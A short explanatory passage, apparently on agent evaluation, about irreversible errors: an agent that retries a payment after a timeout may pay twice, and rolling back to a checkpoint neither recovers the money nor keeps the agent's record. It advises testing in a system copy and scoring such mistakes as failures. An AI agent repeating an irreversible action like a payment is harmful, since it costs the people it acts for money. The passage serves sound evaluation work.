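Agents can't undo some errors. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't prove a request failed, so an agent that repeats a payment after a timeout may pay twice. Restoring the agent's files and conversation to an earlier checkpoint would not return the money, and it would remove the agent's record of the first payment. Experimenters can test such cases safely in a copy of the system. They should count an irreversible mistake as a failure when it happens, even if the agent later completes the task.
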